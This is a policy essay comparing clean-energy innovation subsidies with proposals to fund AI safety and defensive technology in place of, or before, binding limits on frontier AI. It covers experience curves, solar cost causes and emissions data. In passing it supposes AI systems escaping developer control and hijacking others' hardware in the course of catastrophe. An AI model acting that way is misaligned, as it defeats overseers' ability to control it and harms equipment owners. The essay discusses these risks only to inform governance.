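# Can Funding Safety and Defensive Technology Replace Limits on Frontier AI? Lessons from Clean-Energy Innovation Policy

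## Clean-energy subsidies and the proposal to fund AI safety and defence the same way

Governments have spent decades making solar panels and batteries cheap, first by funding research and then by subsidizing purchases. These products eventually displaced some fossil fuel, even where no law capped emissions. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) propose the same approach for technology that makes AI safer or makes the world harder to damage with AI. They would fund this technology instead of restricting the companies that build the most capable systems, or at least before restricting them.

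### Limiting a harmful technology or offering a better one

A government that wants to reduce the harm from a popular technology can set limits, meaning binding rules that cap, delay or forbid an activity. An emission cap on power plants is a limit. Or the government can leave the activity legal and help make an alternative available that people like more, so that they switch to it.

Much of the appeal of better products in climate policy came from frustration with limits. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the hope that government would stop penalizing dirty energy and help make clean energy cheap, and that countries would compete for clean technology instead of arguing over who must cut emissions. Developing countries, where most future energy demand will arise, would buy clean energy because it was also the cheap option. The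 article cautions, however, that innovation is "not a magic recipe" for getting rid of political conflict. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2023), an American think tank, is much less doubtful. It argues that climate solutions can work worldwide only if everybody can adopt them at little or no extra cost or loss of performance, and that policy should "enable change" instead of trying to force it, as it does now.

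There is no serious dispute that innovation mattered. The IPCC, in *Innovation, technology development and transfer*, the United Nations climate panel's chapter on the subject, has high confidence that solar power and LED lighting could not have spread as they did without it. (The panel also warns of rebound effects, where cheaper use leads to more use and eats part of the saving.)

The proposal for AI borrows its funding tools from energy policy:

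- Public research money pays for work that companies neglect because competitors could copy the results.
- A guaranteed price obliges electricity companies to buy solar power at a fixed rate for years, so the builder of a solar farm can borrow against a known income.
- With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot, which gets a first factory built when banks would find it too risky.

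Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, stress that governments should match the policy tool to the technology's maturity. A guaranteed price does nothing for a product that nobody yet knows how to make. This matters for AI because some of the protective technology exists and some is still a research problem.

### What there is to limit or fund in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine what it does, and takes huge amounts of computing power, or "compute". Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model, while others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run and nobody can recall.

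People worry about misuse, where somebody uses a model to do harm, and about loss of control, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Alignment is the work of getting a model's aims right. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", an early definition that Nielsen (2024) quotes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Safeguards are protections developers put around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

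The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) favours layers of safeguards because no single one works every time. It compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut infections substantially. It also describes the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer identifies hazards, models how things could go wrong and shows that the risk stays below a threshold set by the regulator. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to produce these. Safety cases involve both limits and funding. A law forbidding the release of a model without one would be a limit, but somebody has to pay for the science that makes a convincing safety case possible and for regulators able to judge it.

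### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

The idea of steering technology by its timing is older than the current AI industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper on how humanity might end. He starts by arguing that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, some people will build it even if it is banned. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a little illegal production does only a little damage. But a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could kill everyone.

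Bostrom argues that governments can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Under what he calls differential technological development, governments would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors first, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

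In the pages just before the slogan, Bostrom imagines a laboratory that has built a dangerous form of nanotechnology before anyone has a defence. The paper proposes temporary but effective limits on use until countermeasures are in place, with thorough monitoring and, as a last resort, force against countries that refuse to join. So the founding text never offered protective technology as a replacement for limits. It also put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and takes this change as a sign of how hard it is to say which technologies are protective.

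Bostrom returned to the subject in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that steering technology matters even if somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. Funding affects when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and all of these matter. Bostrom also points out that scientists almost never argue that steering is futile when someone proposes to increase their budget. The forum post *Differential technological development* collects the relevant passages.

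Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues made the link to clean energy explicit in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their model case is low-emission technology, where people curb a bad outcome by changing which technologies arrive when, and they propose a similar approach for synthetic biology and AI. They say it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" risky technologies as well as to advance protective ones. They also describe the approach as one way of looking at the problem among others, and not a substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the strategy but keeps the energy example and the option of halting risky technologies.

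*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a summary for a general audience, sorts technologies into four categories. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Category | What it does | Energy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | A coal power plant | A model that can help design a pathogen |
| Safety technology | Makes another technology less dangerous by modifying it | Carbon capture on that plant | Alignment training of that model |
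| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without modifying the source | A sea wall against rising water | Software patching |
| Substitute technology | Delivers the same benefit with less risk | Solar power | A narrow tool that does the job of a general-purpose agent |

Solar power, the famous energy success, belongs in the bottom row because it produced the same electricity as coal plants by other means. It did not make coal plants cleaner or protect anyone from floods. Most of what people want to fund in AI belongs in the two rows above, so the success of solar power is at best indirect evidence that such funding would work.

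It can also be hard to tell whether a technology is defensive. Nielsen notes that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. A funder who wants to pay only for defence has to judge the likely future effects of each technology.

### When the strategy should work

Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, examines when efforts to speed up a protective technology succeed. His chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, uses solar power as its example of peaceful acceleration. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landing probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more as well, but they were products of arms races and took a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. Solar power advanced through persistent interest and steady improvement.

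Sandberg borrows three conditions from earlier work on technological fixes. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem. People should be able to assess its effects by criteria they mostly agree on. Research should improve a technical core that already exists, because entirely new tools may come too late or never. Solar power meets all three well. Electricity from a panel can replace electricity from a coal plant, anyone can count the tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided, and working solar cells existed long before they were cheap.

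Another condition is that research funding can advance the technology, which is easier when the field is understudied or unglamorous. The finished product also has to be safe itself and spread to wherever the danger is. Getting people to use it can be the hard part. Sandberg's example is the locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. The military resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been set to all zeros.

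Funding has one general advantage over bans, which is that a protective project needs only one willing funder, whereas a ban fails if a single actor defects. If twenty funders judge a proposal independently and each has a 10% chance of seeing its merit, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same arithmetic makes dangerous projects hard to stop, and Sandberg's survey of past bans finds none that was watertight.

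Sandberg says that the strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and a mixture of good and bad, and frontier AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. Yet the chapter also treats alignment as a very clear case for the strategy, since powerful AI without any method of making it safe looks disastrous. These claims are compatible only because the first is about the strategy's odds of success and the second is about the need for it. Sandberg's clearest example is the new encryption that can withstand quantum computers. People could see the threat years ahead, the field already existed, and the product acts directly on the problem. A lot of defensive software work resembles this example, but alignment resembles it much less because people still disagree about what a system should be aligned with.

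### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, brought a version of the idea to a much wider audience in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. Buterin wants people to build technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filtering, quickly made vaccines, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true.

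The essay appealed to people who otherwise agree on little. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that both the investor Marc Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a programme for defensive companies, paying founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. But Buterin concedes that decentralized defence often lacks a business model and needs funding as a public good, which is roughly why governments paid for solar research.

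In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin responds to what seemed the most compelling objection from AI safety researchers. They argue that the world could build all the proposed defences if very powerful AI were half a century away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three after that, accelerating beneficial technology won't be enough, and somebody will also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin admits that his 2023 essay had no specific plan for the shorter timeline, and asks what regulation would be worth supporting if the risk is high and the timeline might be five years.

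The first answer is legal liability. People who use AI to cause damage would have to pay for it, and so might the companies that develop or deploy it. More unusually, Buterin also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking, in the course of doing something catastrophic. That would give almost everyone who runs a computer network a reason to buy defensive technology, even without a subsidy.

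If that proved too weak, Buterin would favour a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this would be to build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer laptops. The hardware would stop running unless the chip received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all devices or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military.

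This drastic limit comes from Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology. He describes both measures as temporary stopgaps to buy time for the defences, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

Even then, the defences might not be good enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic view, because defence would have to succeed in every relevant domain and block all weapons of mass destruction, which is a very strong requirement. The paper also says that defensive work could avoid some of the risks.

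### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that enough funding for safety and defensive technology would make binding rules on frontier AI unnecessary. The weak claim is that funding only changes those rules, by making them cheaper to comply with or by letting governments adopt them later or have them cover less. In climate policy, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation comes close to the strong claim. None of the AI writers above quite does. Bostrom wanted temporary limits in the worst cases, Sandbrink's group kept the option of halting a technology, and Buterin ended up suggesting a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI chips.

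The weak claim is easily mistaken for the strong one, but the evidence for them is different. If cheap solar panels made voters more willing to accept an emission cap, that supports the weak claim but not the strong one. Even the weak claim may not fully carry over to AI, because it assumes that limits can wait. Delaying limits is reasonable when harm builds up gradually, as with Bostrom's ozone chemicals, but it is a terrible policy when a single failure is irreversible.

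Checking the comparison starts with how much subsidies contributed to the fall in clean-energy prices, and how far emissions fell where nobody capped them. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has made an argument for safety work based on cost, which raises the question of whether safety gets cheaper with investment, as solar panels did. It is also unclear whether anything could replace frontier AI the way a solar panel replaces a coal plant, or whether safety technology can only be added to the systems it makes safer. Safety research might make models more capable, and people who feel protected might take bigger risks. Solar power spread by persuading millions of buyers, whereas a handful of companies decide whether to train frontier models, and it is unclear what a subsidy would have to offer them.

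## How subsidies made solar panels and batteries cheap

Solar power used to be the most expensive way to produce electricity, the researcher Tobias Schmidt told the journalist David Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Germany and Spain subsidized it heavily anyway by guaranteeing a price for the electricity. This gave people who would never have paid the full cost of a panel a reason to buy one. To meet the new demand, manufacturers built bigger factories and did more research, and panels got cheaper. Later buyers needed smaller subsidies, and eventually many needed none.

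The Germans and Spaniards who paid for the expensive early panels also helped later buyers in countries such as India, who get cheap panels without having paid to bring the price down. But the loop only works if costs fall before the government runs out of money or patience, and whether they do depends on a few numbers.

### The experience curve and the size of the subsidy

An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, relates the unit cost of a product to the total amount ever produced:

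C(x) = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, x₀ is cumulative output at the start, C₀ is the unit cost at the start, and b describes how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels, the learning rate has been about 20% since the 1970s, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

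Suppose a new panel costs $2 per watt, its rival costs $1 per watt, and manufacturers have made 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) of the new panels so far. At a learning rate of 20%, the new panel's cost falls to $1.60 per watt when cumulative output reaches 2 gigawatts, $1.28 at 4 gigawatts and $1.02 at 8 gigawatts. The new panel matches its rival's cost after about 3.1 doublings, when cumulative output reaches about 8.6 gigawatts.

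Until then, the government pays the difference between the cost C(x) and the rival's price P on every watt. Adding up these payments gives:

Total subsidy = ∫ (C(x) − P) dx, from x₀ to 8.6x₀, ≈ 2.1 · P · x₀

The total subsidy is about 2.1 times the rival's price multiplied by the initial cumulative output, or $2.1 billion in this example. If the cost had stayed at $2, subsidizing the same 7.6 gigawatts of new panels would have cost $7.6 billion, and the government would still have to subsidize the next panel.

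The result is very sensitive to the starting assumptions, as the same calculation with other numbers shows:

| Starting cost, relative to rival | Learning rate | Doublings needed | Cumulative output at parity, relative to start | Total subsidy, in multiples of P · x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 20% | 3.1 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 10% | 6.6 | 96 | 16 |
| 3 times | 20% | 4.9 | 30 | 11 |

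Halving the learning rate from 20% to 10% makes the subsidy more than seven times as large, and if the rate is zero, the subsidy never ends. A product that starts at three times its rival's price instead of twice needs about five times the subsidy. This is a good reason to do research before subsidizing purchases, since a laboratory breakthrough can narrow the price gap while there are still few units to pay for.

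The example favors the government in some ways. It assumes that officials know the exact cost and never overpay, that the rival doesn't get any cheaper, and that a dollar spent today matters no more than a dollar saved in twenty years.

### What made solar panels cheaper

The curve describes how fast costs fell but doesn't explain why. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks the decline down by cause. The inflation-adjusted cost of making a panel fell 96%, from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012.

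They wrote an equation for the cost of a panel with three parts: silicon, other materials such as glass, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and equipment. They divided this by the power the panel delivers, and allowed for the units a factory has to throw away, to get the cost per watt. They then filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012 and calculated how much each variable had contributed to the decline in cost. The variables interact. For example, using less silicon saves much more money when silicon is expensive than when it is cheap. They therefore needed a method that made the separate contributions add up to the whole decline.

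The decline had several causes, none of them dominant. The largest was higher efficiency, which accounted for 23%. Panels converted 8% of the sunlight hitting them into electricity in 1980 and 15.2% in 2012, so they produced almost twice the power from nearly the same materials. Cheaper materials other than silicon accounted for 21% of the decline, cheaper silicon for 16%, and using less silicon for 14%. Silicon wafers, the thin slices from which manufacturers make solar cells, went from 500 micrometres thick to 180. The typical factory's output grew from 1 megawatt of panels a year to 1,000, which accounts for only 11% of the decline over the whole period but 36% of the decline after 2001.

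Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these improvements by the activity that produced them. Research and development accounted for 59% of the decline and economies of scale for 22%. Learning-by-doing, which here means small improvements from repeating the same routine on the factory floor, accounted for 7%. Most of the savings came from laboratories and bigger factories, so the term "learning rate" is slightly misleading, at least for solar panels.

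Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the decline to policies that created a market for solar power, such as guaranteed prices. This figure combines the effects of private research, scale and learning-by-doing. The data do not separate public research from private research, so the estimate assumes that each made half of the research contribution, which roughly matches their shares of spending. Even if private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would be roughly a third. The rest of the decline includes the effects of public research and of improvements from outside the solar industry, mostly from the computer chip industry, which had already learned to grow and slice silicon crystals.

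The 60% is a rough estimate that assumes private companies would have done none of this without the policies. That can't be entirely right, because the space industry was buying solar cells before they had many customers on Earth. But satellites would never have needed enough cells to keep a 1,000-megawatt factory busy.

Governments should also keep funding research after sales take off. Research was still a major source of savings after 2001. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, likewise concludes from the work of Trancik's laboratory that research support can keep lowering costs long after a product reaches the market.

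In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, the solar-cell researcher Martin Green (2019) thinks panels would probably still be expensive if particular people and events hadn't come together at the right times, a factor that equations about wafers leave out. If he is right, a government that copies the guaranteed prices may not get the same result, because it can't reproduce those coincidences. A webinar presentation by Ebers and Gregory Nemet, who has long studied the history of solar power, names nine causes, including robust policy support, scientific understanding, niche markets and knowledge from other industries.

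### Batteries, and the price rise of 2026

Battery prices fell almost as much. A lithium-ion battery pack, the complete unit that goes into an electric car, cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. Dugoua and Moscona report an estimate that the price falls by 20 to 25% with each doubling of output, which is at least as large a drop per doubling as for solar panels. The estimate doesn't distinguish between batteries that governments subsidized and batteries that people would have bought anyway, so batteries are weaker evidence for subsidies than solar panels are.

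In 2026 the average price rose 5% to $117, according to BloombergNEF's latest survey, which Kothari reports on in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. (The survey now puts the 2025 price at $111, presumably because it restates older prices for inflation.) The only other annual increase since the survey began in 2010 was in 2022. In North America, tariffs and a shift to local production pushed the price up 16% to $145, while in Europe it fell 4% to $130 as cheap Chinese batteries became easier to get. Chinese packs cost $88, up 2%. The price of batteries for storing grid electricity jumped 23%, partly because of high demand.

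One year of rising prices doesn't refute an experience curve. According to EconoTimes, in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, packs are still 92% cheaper than in 2010 after inflation. BloombergNEF expects prices to resume falling, though more gradually than before. But the experience curve describes costs over long periods, so buyers can still face higher prices in a given year. Prices can also be low for reasons other than technical improvement. McKerracher attributes China's cheap batteries in 2025 partly to overcapacity and fierce price competition.

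Something similar happened to solar power around 2006, when solar manufacturers began using more silicon than the chip industry did. The resulting shortage drove silicon prices up sharply until producers expanded. A subsidy that creates demand faster than suppliers can expand will raise prices for a while, and some of the public money will go to whoever owns the scarce material.

The decline may also slow down. Materials other than silicon made up 32% of the cost of a solar panel in 1980 and 51% in 2012, and factories have less control over the price of materials such as glass than over their own processes. Installation is also a growing share of the total cost. Lena Neij and Nemet argue that hardware now accounts for a shrinking share of what low-carbon technologies cost, according to a summary of their article by IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden. Reducing the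 other costs requires local learning, and what electricians learn in Germany is of limited use for installations in Texas.

### Would costs have fallen anyway?

Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues (2025), in *A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry*, point out that an experience curve can closely fit the data on cost and output without establishing that one causes the other. If the formula leaves out other causes of falling costs, their savings are attributed to production and the learning rate comes out too high.

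An experience curve can appear even when making more of a product does nothing to lower its cost. Suppose the cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to how many units anyone makes, while cumulative output doubles every two years. Cost will then fall by 19% with each doubling (0.9² = 0.81), which looks exactly like an experience curve with a learning rate of 19%, almost the same as the figure for solar panels. A government that subsidized this product to make it cheaper would be wasting its money.

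Lower prices can also cause higher output, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Dugoua and Moscona plot the cost of solar panels against installed capacity and against the number of patents, and both correlations are stronger than −0.97. The charts therefore support the case for research as strongly as the case for subsidies. Similarly, the fall in battery prices has been estimated at 20 to 25% per doubling of output, but also at around 40% per doubling of patent filings. Some researchers put output and knowledge into a single formula, but the two tend to rise together and influence each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

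The engineering approach of Kavlak and colleagues is a better answer because it doesn't rely on the correlation. They start with the physical changes to panels and factories and calculate how much each one saved. Some of those changes clearly needed customers. No company builds a factory that makes 1,000 megawatts of panels a year unless it expects to sell them, and while solar was the most expensive source of electricity, few people would have bought panels without a subsidy. Other changes might have happened anyway, because universities and national laboratories were working on more efficient cells and the chip industry was improving silicon for its own purposes. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most 23% of the decline.

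So subsidies for buyers seem to account for at least a third of the decline, and quite possibly more than half. Nobody can work out from a cost equation when panels would have become cheap without those subsidies. Research alone might have made them cheap decades later, or companies might have lost interest first.

Even if increased production does cause costs to fall, the learning rate may not last. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues note a long-running dispute about whether the rate stays constant as a technology matures, and some researchers think the learning curve only fits the early stages, when output is growing exponentially. It is therefore risky to budget for the next five doublings of cumulative production by assuming that costs will fall as fast as they did over the last five.

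### Why nuclear plants never got cheap

Building more of a technology doesn't always make it cheaper. Nuclear power, for example, has become more expensive in the United States in recent decades, according to *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* in the newsletter Climateer.

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and found two characteristics that help explain why the rates differ. The first is design complexity, meaning how many components a technology has and how strongly they depend on each other. Schmidt suggests asking whether upgrading one component forces you to change others. If you put a better battery of the same voltage in a phone, the phone still works. If you keep lengthening a wind turbine's blades without changing other parts, it will eventually fall apart. The second is the need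 for customization. A solar panel looks much the same in India and Switzerland, but a power plant that burns plant matter has to suit whatever the local farms and forests produce.

Each characteristic has three levels, and the combinations give three types of technology:

| Type | Characteristics | Examples | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardized | Solar panels, LED lamps | Solar panel costs fell about 20% per doubling |
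| 2 | Moderately complex, moderately customized, or both | Wind turbines, rooftop solar systems | Wind turbine makers moved from many local designs to shared platforms |
| 3 | Very complex or highly customized | Nuclear plants, carbon capture plants, building renovation | American nuclear costs rose; carbon capture projects learned little from each other |

Complexity slows learning because engineers can't predict how a complicated system will behave and have to build one to find out. A nuclear plant can take ten years from the first feasibility study to the start of operation, so testing an idea can take that long. Engineers at a solar factory can change the production line and see the result much sooner. Customization is also a problem because much of what engineers know about a customized technology becomes obsolete when they move to a new place, as IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the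 role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains.

However, a product can be too simple to improve much. Schmidt's example is a stone axe, which takes about five steps to make. A solar panel is a simple object, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and each is an opportunity to cut costs. The ideal candidate for a subsidy seems to be a simple product with a complicated manufacturing process.

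A technology can change type. Wind turbines became more standardized over time, and developers of small modular reactors hope to do the same for nuclear power. France and South Korea kept nuclear costs fairly modest by repeating standard designs, but other countries did not benefit much. Malhotra and Schmidt therefore doubt that national subsidies are enough for the third type. They want governments to coordinate research and demonstration projects across borders, so that whoever builds the next carbon capture plant can learn from the last one.

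One weakness of the typology is that placing a technology in it requires judgement. Someone could easily call a technology complex because it failed to get cheaper, and then explain the failure by its complexity. Malhotra and Schmidt ask for more systematic ways to measure both characteristics. Anyone applying the typology to AI safety will face the same difficulty.

Wilson (2023) presents a comparison, first published in *Science* in 2020, that ranks energy technologies by the size and cost of a single unit, from small, mass-produced units to giant plants built one at a time. The smaller technologies tended to be less complex, improve faster with experience and spread faster. One reason is that small units allow many more attempts for the same money, and one failure doesn't bankrupt a company. Still, unit cost explains only about 22% of the variation in how long a technology took to go from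 1% to 50% of its market, so being small helps but doesn't guarantee fast adoption.

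## How far cheap clean energy has cut emissions without binding limits

Cheap solar panels help the climate only if people burn less coal, oil or gas because of them. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project, which tallies the world's emissions every year, projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the fall comes from oil, which the war with Iran made scarce, while coal emissions are still rising by 0.6%. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so total emissions may even grow slightly.

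The year before, energy-related emissions rose by 0.4% to a record, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Fossil emissions in 2025 were about 10% higher than in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025), which uses an earlier edition of the global budget. But growth in total emissions, including those from deforestation, slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

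Cheap clean energy should have made the most difference in electricity. This table combines 2025 figures from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual survey by an energy think tank, with the Global Carbon Project's 2026 projections.

| | Clean share of electricity, 2025 | Change in power-sector emissions, 2025 | Projected change in all fossil emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 43% | about 0% | −0.4% |
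| China | 42% | −0.7% | −0.9% |
| United States | 43% | +3.1% | −1.3% |
| European Union | 71% | +0.2% | −1.5% |
| India | 27% | −2.9% | +4.4% |

The clean share includes power from nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams, many of them decades old. Wind and solar supply only 17% of the world's electricity and 30% of the EU's, so in each case more than half of the clean share has little to do with the recent fall in prices.

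### Replacing coal or meeting new demand

If a country's electricity demand is flat, a new solar farm lets coal and gas plants burn less fuel. If demand is growing, the solar farm may only cover the growth while the old plants burn as much fuel as before.

In China in 2025, new clean power both met rising demand and replaced some fossil generation. Electricity demand grew by 503 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours), while clean generation grew by 561 TWh. About 90% of the new clean power therefore met new demand. The other 58 TWh, about 10%, replaced fossil generation, which fell by 56 TWh. (The small difference is presumably due to rounding and trade.)

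The year 2025 was also unusually good. Between 2022 and 2025, China's electricity demand grew by an average of 513 TWh a year. Clean sources met 76% of that growth, and fossil fuels supplied the remaining roughly 120 TWh a year. Over those four years, the world's largest clean-energy building programme did not reduce China's existing coal and gas generation.

India's fossil generation also fell in 2025, by 52 TWh. Ember estimates that mild temperatures reduced demand by 32 TWh, and hydroelectric dams produced 21 TWh more, mainly because of a strong monsoon. Together, these two effects account for about the whole decline. However, Carbon Brief's *India's power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026) reports that the sector's emissions did not grow between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, which is harder to attribute to one wet year alone.

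Pakistan is probably the best example of cheap solar panels displacing fossil fuel without an emissions cap. Solar power rose from 3% to 22% of its electricity in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of liquefied gas planned for 2026 and 2027, according to IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*. Fossil generation fell even though demand grew by 4.5% a year from 2022 to 2025.

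Worldwide, clean power is close to doing more than meeting the growth in electricity demand. Fossil fuels met 73% of that growth in the late 2000s, 36% in the late 2010s and 29% from 2020 to 2024. In 2025 they met none of it, and fossil generation fell by 0.2%. Earlier declines this century had come only in recessions or exceptionally mild years. This decline may not last, because the IEA expects emissions from power generation to rise by about 1% in 2026 as data centres, air conditioners and electric vehicles use more electricity (Holder, 2026, *CO2 from global power generation to rise one per cent in 2026*).

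### A world without wind and solar

Some people conclude from this record that clean energy isn't replacing fossil fuels at all. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that new energy sources have usually remained tied to the old ones. Coal mines needed huge amounts of timber to hold up their tunnels, and the oil industry relied on steel made with coal. Vaclav Smil, who has written many books on energy, likewise thinks renewables are adding to fossil fuels rather than replacing them.

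The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026), in *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?*, answers that this compares today's world with the past, when it should be compared with a world without wind and solar. People would have bought air conditioners and wanted the electricity to run them even if nobody had built wind farms, and something else would have had to supply it.

Hausfather estimates that wind and solar avoided about 23 billion tonnes of power-sector emissions between 2006 and 2025. The calculation assumes that each country's wind and solar generation stayed at its 2005 level and that its own mix of coal, gas and oil in each year supplied the difference. Under that assumption, power-sector emissions in 2025 would have been 16.9 billion tonnes instead of 13.2 billion, or 28% higher. The total avoided would be 15 billion tonnes if gas had supplied the whole difference, and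 30 billion if coal had.

This calculation assumes that each unit of wind or solar power displaces one unit of fossil power. Hausfather cites a 2024 study by Brantley Liddle that found roughly one-for-one displacement for coal and oil. The calculation also assumes that, without wind and solar, people would have used just as much electricity and governments would have built no extra nuclear plants or dams. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true emissions cut is smaller, but only a very large error would reduce it to zero.

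Fossil fuel use has grown, as Fressoz and Smil say, but it would have grown more without clean energy, as Hausfather says. In China, practically all of the 561 TWh counts as displacement by Hausfather's standard, but only about a tenth of it replaced electricity that coal and gas plants had generated the year before. A government deciding whether cheap energy can replace a limit needs both numbers. An emissions cap, if people obey it, keeps emissions from exceeding a set level. Cheap solar power makes emissions lower than they would have been, but their level still depends on how fast demand grows.

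### Where there is no cheap substitute

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that switching to clean electricity could cut about 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. The other 40% comes from sources such as aircraft, ships, industrial heat and farming, where the clean option costs more or is still at an early stage. Cheap solar panels don't give an airline a reason to pay extra for clean fuel.

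Even within electricity, solar power is only a partial substitute for fossil fuels, because people also use electricity at night. In India, solar power covers about a quarter of midday demand, but coal still met more than three-quarters of the growth in demand between 6 pm and 6 am in 2025. Batteries can fix this, and the world is adding them quickly, but those installed in 2025 could shift only about 14% of that year's new solar output to other hours. Ember estimates that solar power with batteries now costs about the same as, or less than, power from a new Indian coal plant. Old coal plants are harder to undercut, because their owners have already paid for construction and only need to cover fuel and upkeep.

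These gaps help explain why the whole energy system has changed so much less than the market for solar panels. Fossil fuels supplied 85% of the world's primary energy in 2000 and still supply 81%, according to figures compiled by Dugoua and Moscona. These shares overstate the importance of fossil fuels, since perhaps two-thirds of their energy escapes as waste heat. Even so, coal, oil and gas grew by 6%, 9% and 21% over the past decade, while wind and solar grew fivefold, as Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) reports.

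### Searching 1,500 policies for large cuts

Emissions data alone don't show which policies caused the cuts that did happen. Researchers usually pick a policy and check whether emissions fell afterwards. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, instead used an algorithm to search for sudden drops in emissions, then looked for policies that might explain them.

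The algorithm used a version of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one country with that in a control group. Suppose emissions from one country's power plants fall by 25% while those in the control group fall by 5%. The method attributes the extra 20 percentage points to something particular to that country. Stechemesser and colleagues adjusted for economic growth, population, weather and each country's existing trend. They searched for such drops in electricity, industry, buildings and transport in 41 countries. The algorithm had no data on when or where governments had acted. The researchers then compared the drops it found with a database of about 1,500 policies.

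The study found 69 large drops in emissions, averaging 19.4%. In 63 of them, a government had introduced or tightened at least one policy within about two years. Those 63 drops totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most of the 1,500 policies studied therefore had no large effect that the algorithm could detect.

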